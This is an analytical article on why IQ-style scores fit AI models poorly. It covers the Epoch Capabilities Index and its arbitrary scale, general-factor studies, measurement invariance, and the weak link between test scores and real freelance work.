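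Canary Institute calls its figure a math IQ, and it does not measure general IQ. Even people with an extreme rank in one ability usually have a less extreme rank overall. If mathematical and general ability had a correlation of 0.6, people 4.71 SDs above the mean in mathematics would average 0.6 × 4.71 = 2.8 SDs above it in general ability, an IQ of 142. No such correlation is known for machines. AlphaProof came within one point of a gold medal in 2024, which gives it a math IQ of 170, but it was built to write formal proofs and could not hold a conversation.

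This method can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any of the 8 billion people alive. The best of 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so the calculator's "arithmetic IQ" is at least 195. A calculator a thousand times as fast gets the same figure, because it also ranks above everyone.

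### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many readers take Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index for an IQ, partly because leading models scored about 150 to 174 on it in 2026. The index has a firmer statistical basis than AI IQ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A benchmark can't separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score zero, or two excellent models if both score 100 percent, so models from 2023 and 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common. But models from the years between were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and their results make it possible to compare the 2023 and 2026 models.

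The index now uses 41 benchmarks. It applies item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI the exponent is −0.21 × 4.6 = −0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59 percent. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

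Software estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model therefore gains most from doing well on benchmarks where other models score low. Each model's result comes with a range of uncertainty. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an index value.

### Why the index looks like an IQ

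The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. So would multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. The data therefore cannot determine the scale, and Epoch AI had to choose two points to fix it, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, to 150.

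If those numbers were 300 and 500, a model that now scores 154.6 would score 546. If they were 50 and 60, it would score 62.3. Epoch AI writes that the index resembles an IQ test because both are meant to measure one broad ability behind many tasks, but that the index's scale is arbitrary and its absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

A score of 100 represents the average person on the IQ scale, but on Epoch AI's index it represents the level of MPT-30B, an open model from 2023, according to a table that Epoch AI published in September 2026. A 15-point step on the index also doesn't correspond to one standard deviation, as it does on the IQ scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index when it came out in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. About one person in 2.5 million would have an IQ of 174, whereas the index score places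 the model 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Differences between models' scores are informative, within limits. When Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. Scores can also shift when new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested.

The formula reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9 percent by itself implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would imply only 22. A model's other scores reduce the effect in the full calculation, but Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on the value used for perfect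 scores. This value will matter more as models improve, since the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is already 100 percent.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page on the researcher who leads work on the index, lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher on software engineering, so an index with more programming tasks could have reversed their order. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

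### Placing people on the index

Readers could learn more about human ability from the index if it also included people. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add them by collecting published results from people who had taken the same benchmarks, sorting those people into groups, and entering each group in the calculation as if it were another model.

The first result made no sense. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI, and the index rewards success on whatever AI finds hard. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and lost points there. The researchers then removed eight benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones, and got the expected order:

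| Group | Capability | AI model at about the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus (slightly higher) |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | GPT-5 (lower, at 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | – |

These numbers use the Rosetta Stone paper's original scale, before any conversion to 130 and 150, so 0.55 cannot be compared with the published index values.

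The order of the groups is weak evidence that the scale works for people, because the researchers chose the benchmarks partly to produce a sensible order. Most groups also have only two to four results. On one set of mathematics problems, the only result for skilled generalists is one computer science student's score of 40 percent. The top performers have different kinds of expertise, and include a three-time IMO gold medalist and the best player on GeoBench, a geography benchmark. On the science test GPQA Diamond, experts scored 69.7 percent in one study and 81.2 percent in another, so a human norm based on experts would depend heavily on which study was used. People with or working toward doctorates in other fields scored 21.9 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

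The researchers conclude that on technical benchmarks, AI models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. They add that this does not mean a model can do an expert's job, since benchmarks leave out unclear goals, other people and work that lasts weeks. None of the five groups is a random sample of the population, so even with perfect data we could not use the table to determine which value corresponds to an IQ of 100.

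### Gemini 3.1 Pro on three scales

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, has a score on each of the three scales that people most often read as AI IQs. Claude Opus 4.6, released two weeks earlier, is a useful comparison.

| Scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | What 100 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway test, puzzles in words | 141 | 130 | The average person, by Mensa Norway's norms |
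| AI IQ | about 131 | about 129 | Whatever results Shea's curves set at 100 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 | 154.6 | 155.0 | About the level of MPT-30B |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro's three scores were all IQs, the model would be as rare as one person in 52 by AI IQ, one in 320 by the Mensa test and one in 7,300 by Epoch AI's index. Only the Mensa score comes from an IQ test with human norms, and those norms apply poorly to a model that reads the puzzles as text.

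Epoch AI's margin of error is too small to explain the disagreement. Its 90 percent range for Gemini 3.1 Pro ran from 152.5 to 157.1, far above the other two scores. That range covers uncertainty about the model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, not relative to people. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* now lists the model at 156, 38th among 240 models.

The gap between the two models also depends on the scale. Gemini is 11 points ahead of Claude on the Mensa puzzles and about 2 ahead on AI IQ. On Epoch AI's index they are level, because the difference of 0.4 is much smaller than the uncertainty. A buyer who saw only the Mensa scores would expect a large difference in ability that the broader measures do not confirm.

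Even the distance between an old model and a new one depends on the scale. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, AI IQ rises about 61 points, from 75 to 136, while Epoch AI's index rises about 33, from 126.0 to 158.7. The two scales draw on some of the same benchmarks and both show a very large improvement, but the rise on AI IQ is nearly twice as many points.

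## Whether one number can describe both people and AI systems

The scales that people read as AI IQs give different distances between the same two models. A person's results also vary from one mental test to another, but little enough that one number can summarize them. AI models' results are similarly consistent across tests, possibly for other reasons, but that consistency alone does not put models and people on the same scale.

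### Why one number works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score 130 on one average 115 on the other. Individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the first score is a useful but rough guide to the second.

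Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, which psychologists write as *g*. A simple way to estimate it is to look for the weighted sum of all the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between people's results. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, this sum captures

share of variance = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

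For 12 unrelated tests, the share is one twelfth, or about 8 percent. If every pair of tests correlates at *r* = 0.5, it is 54 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical share in people.

The choice of tests hardly affects the general factor. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The general factor also strongly predicts a person's job performance, education and health, so an IQ score measures more than skill at IQ tests.

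Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. It may be a real capacity, such as mental speed, that every test draws on. Or each test may use many small abilities, some of which any two tests share, so scores would correlate even without a single underlying capacity. Psychologists can use IQ to predict school grades without settling this question because they have checked the prediction on people. Researchers would have to check separately what an AI model's score predicts.

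### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. The general factor is stronger in models than in people by this measure.

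The tests themselves explain part of the difference. Half of them had about 300 questions or more, which would tire a person but not a model, and longer tests measure ability more precisely. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. All 12 tests were also text-only, while a full human IQ test includes spatial tasks. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the general factor in models still looks unusually strong.

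*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported a similar result in 2026, with a single factor accounting for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The exact share depends on the method and the choice of benchmarks, so the rise from 66 to 75 percent does not show that the factor has become stronger.

Some analyses find more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), and the *ADELE technical blog* points out that this conflicts with Ilić's single factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first accounts for about half the variance and reflects success on all the benchmarks. The second is high for models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks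 but relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This dimension is only borderline significant, but it suggests that two models with equal overall scores can have different strengths.

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. The analysis used four benchmarks, covering broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and grouped the models by release date:

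| Release period | Models | Share of variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the share peaked while every company was training larger and larger models in much the same way, and fell when companies began to specialize, for example in long reasoning or programming.

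The last figure is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real connection between the benchmarks. The first factor still accounted for 64 percent or more in about one shuffle out of 20, and this would happen more often with only four models. By late 2024 the best models were also close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, and when every score is nearly perfect, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Krakauer calls the appearance of a second factor suggestive but unconfirmed.

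The fall between the two middle periods has somewhat better support. In an analysis that added a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, the share fell from 92 percent in the first of these periods to 77 percent in the second, though each period had only seven models.

### Why models' scores rise together

A strong general factor does not show that models have one underlying ability. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose that release date accounts for 60 percent of the variance on each of two benchmarks and that the remaining differences have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between the benchmarks is then

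√0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6

That is higher than the average correlation between human tests, even though the two skills are linked only through release date. The 60 percent assumption is realistic, since Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark.

A group of children aged 6 to 16 would show the same effect. The older ones have larger vocabularies, solve harder puzzles and wear bigger shoes, so shoe size would correlate with test scores. Publishers of IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age. When Krakauer similarly removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor in models but not most of it.

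Size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of weights. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights and more gradually after that. Kearns (2025) also studied the effect of size, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics benchmark lacks it if models do well mainly because they have memorized the answers. Models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns corrected for size. The corrected figure happens to be about the level found in people.

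Kearns then tried to separate size from ability with a new statistical model. A conventional analysis had found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks share. The new model instead found two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent, and a smaller one with 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But the new model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. A version with this curve but without the correction for size gave almost the same result, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the curve rather than the correction.

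If larger models really do reason better, correcting for size also removes some of the ability that the researchers want to measure. The correction shows how much of the agreement between tests is associated with size, but not whether size produces one broad ability or many separate ones.

Shared training data can have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover law, history, programming and arithmetic. A developer that collects more text or filters it better may improve a model's performance in all these subjects together, even if the subjects have little else in common.

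Developers also work on many skills deliberately. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on 19 benchmarks. Epoch AI offers two explanations for such results, and benchmark scores look much the same under both. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer that raises it gets improvements everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

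A model with a high general score should also do well on a task nobody trained it for in the deep world, as a person with a high IQ tends to, but the score gives no reason to expect this in the contingent world. Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive strengths as slight evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in programming did not automatically make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unfamiliar task would be a better test, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unfamiliar because they don't know what a company has trained its models on.

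### Comparing models with each other and with people

Even a perfect general factor among models would not put them on a human scale. Suppose three models answer 70, 80 and 90 percent of a set of law questions correctly, and find 5, 10 and 15 percent of the shapes hidden in a set of drawings. Their scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single number describes all the differences between the models. If an average person gets 35 percent on the law questions and 95 percent on the drawings, that person ranks below all three models on the first test and above them on the second.

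Factor analysis shows which models do better than others, but a comparison with people also depends on which tasks are hard for a model. If different tasks are hard for people and for models, their relative positions depend on how many tasks of each kind the test includes. This is probably why average people ranked above experts when the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first tried to place people on Epoch AI's scale.

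### Equal totals from different answers

In psychology, comparing two groups on one test formally requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of giving any particular set of answers, whichever group they belong to.

An invented test with 40 questions shows what happens when the requirement fails:

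| Type of question | Right answers by a person | Right answers by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (10 questions) | 6 | 10 |
| Repeating digits backward (10) | 6 | 10 |
| Matrices (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Counting hidden shapes (10) | 6 | 0 |
| Total (40) | 24 | 24 |

If the norm sample averages 24 with an SD of 6, the person and the model both have an IQ of 100. The person's score is a fair guide to how they do on each part of the test, but the model does much better than average on some parts and much worse on the rest. An employer who needs someone to count items in photographs could reasonably hire the person but not use the model.

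Now suppose the publisher replaces the hidden shapes with ten more vocabulary questions and keeps the same norms. The person gets 6 of the new questions right and still has an IQ of 100. The model gets all ten right, for a total of 34, which raises its IQ from 100 to 125 even though its abilities haven't changed. Such a change would matter little among people, because those who are good at one part tend to be good at the others.

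Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the model might get exactly 24 every time. A researcher has to compare individual questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual method, which starts from a formula for each question:

score on the question = *α* + *λ* × ability + noise

Here *α* reflects how easy the question is, and *λ*, called the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the ability. The researcher estimates both numbers separately for people and for models. If either number differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, equal total scores do not imply equal ability. A weaker form of invariance requires only the loadings to match.

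There are signs that people and models find different things hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* compared ten models with a small group of people on the same three kinds of task. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen a box without good reason. On the hard picture version, people scored 0.88 out of 1 from memory. With a record of their earlier moves, they scored about 0.98 across all versions of the task. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got the same information in words as well as in a picture. So people mainly had trouble remembering, which the models did not have to do, and at least some of the models had trouble using pictures.

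Matrix puzzles showed a similar reversal. People solved about 81 percent of them as pictures but only 43 to 44 percent as strings of symbols, while models generally did better with symbols. The researchers also compared which conditions each test-taker found hard across the tasks. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The other eight models showed no agreement or tended to do relatively well where people struggled. The 81 percent comes from earlier research, and the other human results come from only 9 to 11 people. Two of the strongest models resembled people, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

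### Should researchers give human tests to AI models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure AI and develop tests made for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

They argue first that publishers choose and score questions according to how people answer them, so the same scoring may not work for a model. They also argue that psychologists developed the concepts of human intelligence and personality to explain differences between people, who have bodies and social lives. The traits that best explain differences between models may be quite different.

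They also object that researchers often accept weak evidence of a match. In a personality questionnaire, for instance, a model that always picks the same answer can get an ordinary score, because agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. An ordinary score therefore does not show that the model has a human-like personality.

IQ questions have right answers, so a model cannot get a high score this way. The argument about personality is therefore stronger than the one about intelligence. Solving difficult new matrix puzzles shows that a model can solve such puzzles, whatever we call that ability, but it is uncertain how much else we can infer from it.

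Sühr and colleagues also discuss a strong reply, which they attribute to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, that a benchmark can be useful for ranking models even if nobody knows exactly what trait it measures. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed the same. A Mensa score could likewise show that one model is better than another, even if the score doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

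Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks on the condition that the models have learned from the same data, which keeps the rankings stable. Language models from different companies have learned from different data, and a developer can raise a model's total by training it on one part of a test. The broad benchmark MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent on law gains about 353 right answers, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 61. A company that wanted a higher total would train its model on law, but nobody would say that this made the model more generally intelligent.

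However, Hardt's reply does not justify using the IQ scale. Giving a model an IQ score also compares it with people, and it is this comparison that requires measurement invariance.

*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes the psychologist Taylor Webb's work on GPT-3. Webb turned matrix puzzles into sequences of numbers that could not have been in the training data, and GPT-3 did better than a group of students on some of the tests. It then failed a task that children solve easily, working out how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with a cardboard tube and other objects. The first result was real evidence of reasoning, but it did not imply the other abilities it would have implied in a student. GPT-3 is an old model, and its failure with gumballs does not show what current models can do.

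### Predicting performance outside the test

Human IQ scores predict performance outside the test. If a model's score did the same, disputes about what the test measures would matter less. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined this for attitudes in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighborhoods to people looking for housing, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores did not match the models' behavior. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way.

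*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* compared AI models' scores on picture matrices, the kind of puzzle behind Tracking AI's public IQ scores, with their scores on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also uses visual puzzles, but only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Psychologists use matrices as a standard measure of reasoning in people because they expect the results to apply well beyond the puzzles. The correlations are based on at most ten models, and only six for ARC-AGI-2, so they could change considerably with more data.

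Paid work is a more practical test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index that October to measure how well AI agents carry out complete projects from many sectors of the economy. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

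Several months before the index appeared, OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test, higher than about 99 percent of people. But the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested automated only 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

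In the 13 months after the index appeared, the best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold. The IQ scale could not have shown this improvement. A perfect score on the Mensa test corresponds to roughly 151, so a model at 136 can gain at most 15 points, or about five puzzles.

The scores also rank models differently, as far as anyone can compare them. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 141 on the Mensa test, and GPT-5.2 completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 130 on the version in words and completed 4.17 percent. The difference is only ten projects against six, so it could be due to chance. The software around the models also differed, since Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The Center for AI Safety also used better supporting software for the three newest models it tested, so some of the later improvement may not come from the models.

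A low automation rate does not prove that an IQ score is wrong. Most people with an IQ of 136 would also fail nearly all these projects, because they have never learned animation, architecture or whatever else the client needs. IQ predicts who will do better among people with similar opportunities to learn, not who can already do a given job. But the comparison does refute the common reading that an AI model with an IQ score of 136 can do the work of a highly intelligent professional.

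Broader measures of ability have some of the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro, which led on 19 benchmarks when it came out, completed only three of the projects, or 1.25 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

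### Uneven ability

Researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence" because a model can be excellent at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that this does not hold for AI.

In one of Mitchell's examples, a school arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of those five. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. Such details may also distract a person who can solve the original problem, but we would not expect them to distract a strong mathematician.

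Mitchell's account can be consistent with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because most of those correlations are between models' total scores, and a total can hide many isolated failures. If one model fails 10 percent of the questions on every benchmark and another fails 20 percent, every benchmark will rank the first model higher. But a user can't tell from the scores which questions either model will get wrong, or whether those questions would be easy for a person.

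Release dates also affect how strong the correlations look. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that models from very different years rank similarly on almost any test. A general score is therefore less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month than that figure suggests.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the most extreme example of uneven ability. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. An IQ test could not measure such an achievement, because its questions are short, have known answers, and must be solvable by at least some of the people in the norm sample. That same month, the AI system with the best published result on the Remote Labor Index still fell below professional standard on about 141 of 240 freelance projects.

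A human mathematician would probably fail even more of those projects, since they require training in many different professions. Claude Fable 5.2 can therefore do a wider range of work than any one freelancer, but it fails at work that an ordinary freelancer in the right field does for a living. An IQ of 150 would understate what AI systems have done in mathematics and overstate how reliably they can do other paid work.

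## Converting computing power into IQ points

Several writers have nevertheless tried to estimate how many IQ points extra computing power adds. The best-known figure is from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* reported in February 2025 that he said AI was gaining roughly one standard deviation (SD) of IQ, or 15 points, every year. Altman added that this was "not scientifically accurate" and "just a vibe".

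A rate per year is not a rate per computer, because hardware is only one of the things that change in a year. By the Epoch AI estimates that Toby Ord cites, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, fourfold from hardware and threefold from better algorithms. Twelvefold is 1.08 orders of magnitude, so Altman's rate works out as

15 / 1.08 ≈ 14 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute

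If hardware accounted for the entire yearly gain, dividing that gain by 0.60, the base-10 logarithm of 4, would give 25 IQ points per tenfold increase in computing power. But if algorithms stopped improving and hardware kept growing fourfold a year, the yearly gain would fall to about 8 points. Mike Cook, a researcher at King's College London, told TechCrunch that practice on IQ questions may also account for part of the rise.

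### The yearly trend on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a measured yearly rate, though not in IQ points. Epoch AI drew a straight line through ten record-setting models that didn't use long reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it rises by 6 index points a year. A second line, through 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

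The second line has held up well so far. Extended to mid-November 2026, it predicts that the next record score will be about 168, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that month and scored 174, the top of that range, but Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month. The exact rates depend on the date that separates the two lines. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* used data back to December 2021, split them at April 2024, and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

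The resemblance between 14 or 15 index points a year and Altman's 15 IQ points is a coincidence, because the size of an index point is arbitrary.

More hardware alone cannot explain the faster pace. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to pre-train. In *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, Tillman (2026) attributes the acceleration mainly to models that learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. This method also takes compute, both in training and for every answer, but the companies had to invent it before they could use extra chips for it.

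Part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models. These benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, which could make steady progress look like acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML. That fits Lewis's explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's own, that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's setting, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

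### Index points per tenfold increase in training compute

To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have to compare models that differ in size but not in method. Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's Llama models and the formula

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, which is roughly constant within a model family, and *k* is the return on compute. The average *k* was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.39 units on the paper's original scale. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and 20 points above it on the published index, so one unit equals about 24 index points. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 9 index points. By family, the gain is 10 points for the first Llama models, 11 for Llama 2 and 7 for Llama 3.1.

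The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check. Within each of these two families, Meta trained models of different sizes on about the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to the number of weights.

| Models compared | Compute multiplied by | Gain in index points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion weights | 10 | 15.2 | 15 |
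| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 | 3.5 | 5 |

The last row suggests that returns shrink as models grow, as Mertens and colleagues also found with MMLU-Pro. The row is weak evidence because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. All these models are also old, and none was trained to reason at length.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 index points, fourfold growth each year adds between 5 and 6. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year and that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. That leaves about 0.25 units, or roughly 6 index points, for compute. They stress that the split is very uncertain. The yearly contribution of algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, depending on which family is used to estimate *k*.

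### The argument for 50 IQ points

The highest current estimate is that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points. The argument for it compares the steepness of two sets of curves.

The first set describes AI models. As developers release better models, scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The climb from 10 to 90 percent typically takes six months to two years, with an average of about a year. Effective compute grows about tenfold in a year, so the average climb requires about one order of magnitude more effective compute.

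The second set, from item response theory, plots a person's chance of answering a particular IQ question correctly against their IQ. These curves are also S-shaped, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent typically spans 25 to 70 or more IQ points, with an average of around 50. If this climb represents the same amount of intelligence in both sets, one order of magnitude of effective compute equals about 50 IQ points. Each step is rough, so the range is 25 to 100 points.

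The argument also supports Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Between about 70 and 145, the bell-curve IQ scale closely matches the one based on item response theory. So if benchmark curves are regular when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, each additional IQ point should correspond to multiplying compute by the same factor.

One objection is that the curves get their shape from the way people choose benchmarks. Nobody publishes a new test that current models already do very well on, and designers set the difficulty so that models will not reach the top too soon. Scores on any fixed test must also level off near 100 percent. The curves might therefore look much the same no matter how fast AI was improving.

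Defenders of the rate reply that the logarithmic scale still gives the simplest description, because on it the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide. On an ordinary scale they would be lopsided, and each later benchmark would span far more compute than the one before. This is a reasonable defense of the logarithm, but it does not justify the figure of 50, which depends on the curves' width. If designers mixed more easy and hard questions into each benchmark, scores would take two years to climb instead of one, and the same calculation would give 25 points.

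The comparison is also uneven, because the human curves are for single questions and the AI curves are for whole benchmarks. A benchmark's curve averages over questions of different difficulty, so it is wider than the curve for a typical question. Correcting for this would raise the estimate above 50.

Other data point strongly the other way. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, rise by about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 80/17 = 4.7 orders of magnitude rather than one. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25 percent, scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase, and the corresponding climb takes five orders of magnitude. Spreading 50 IQ points over about five orders of magnitude gives only 10 points per tenfold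 increase. The trends are noisy, and newer models did better than older ones with the same compute. But they suggest that when a benchmark goes from very hard to nearly solved in a single year, most of the gain comes from something other than a larger training run.

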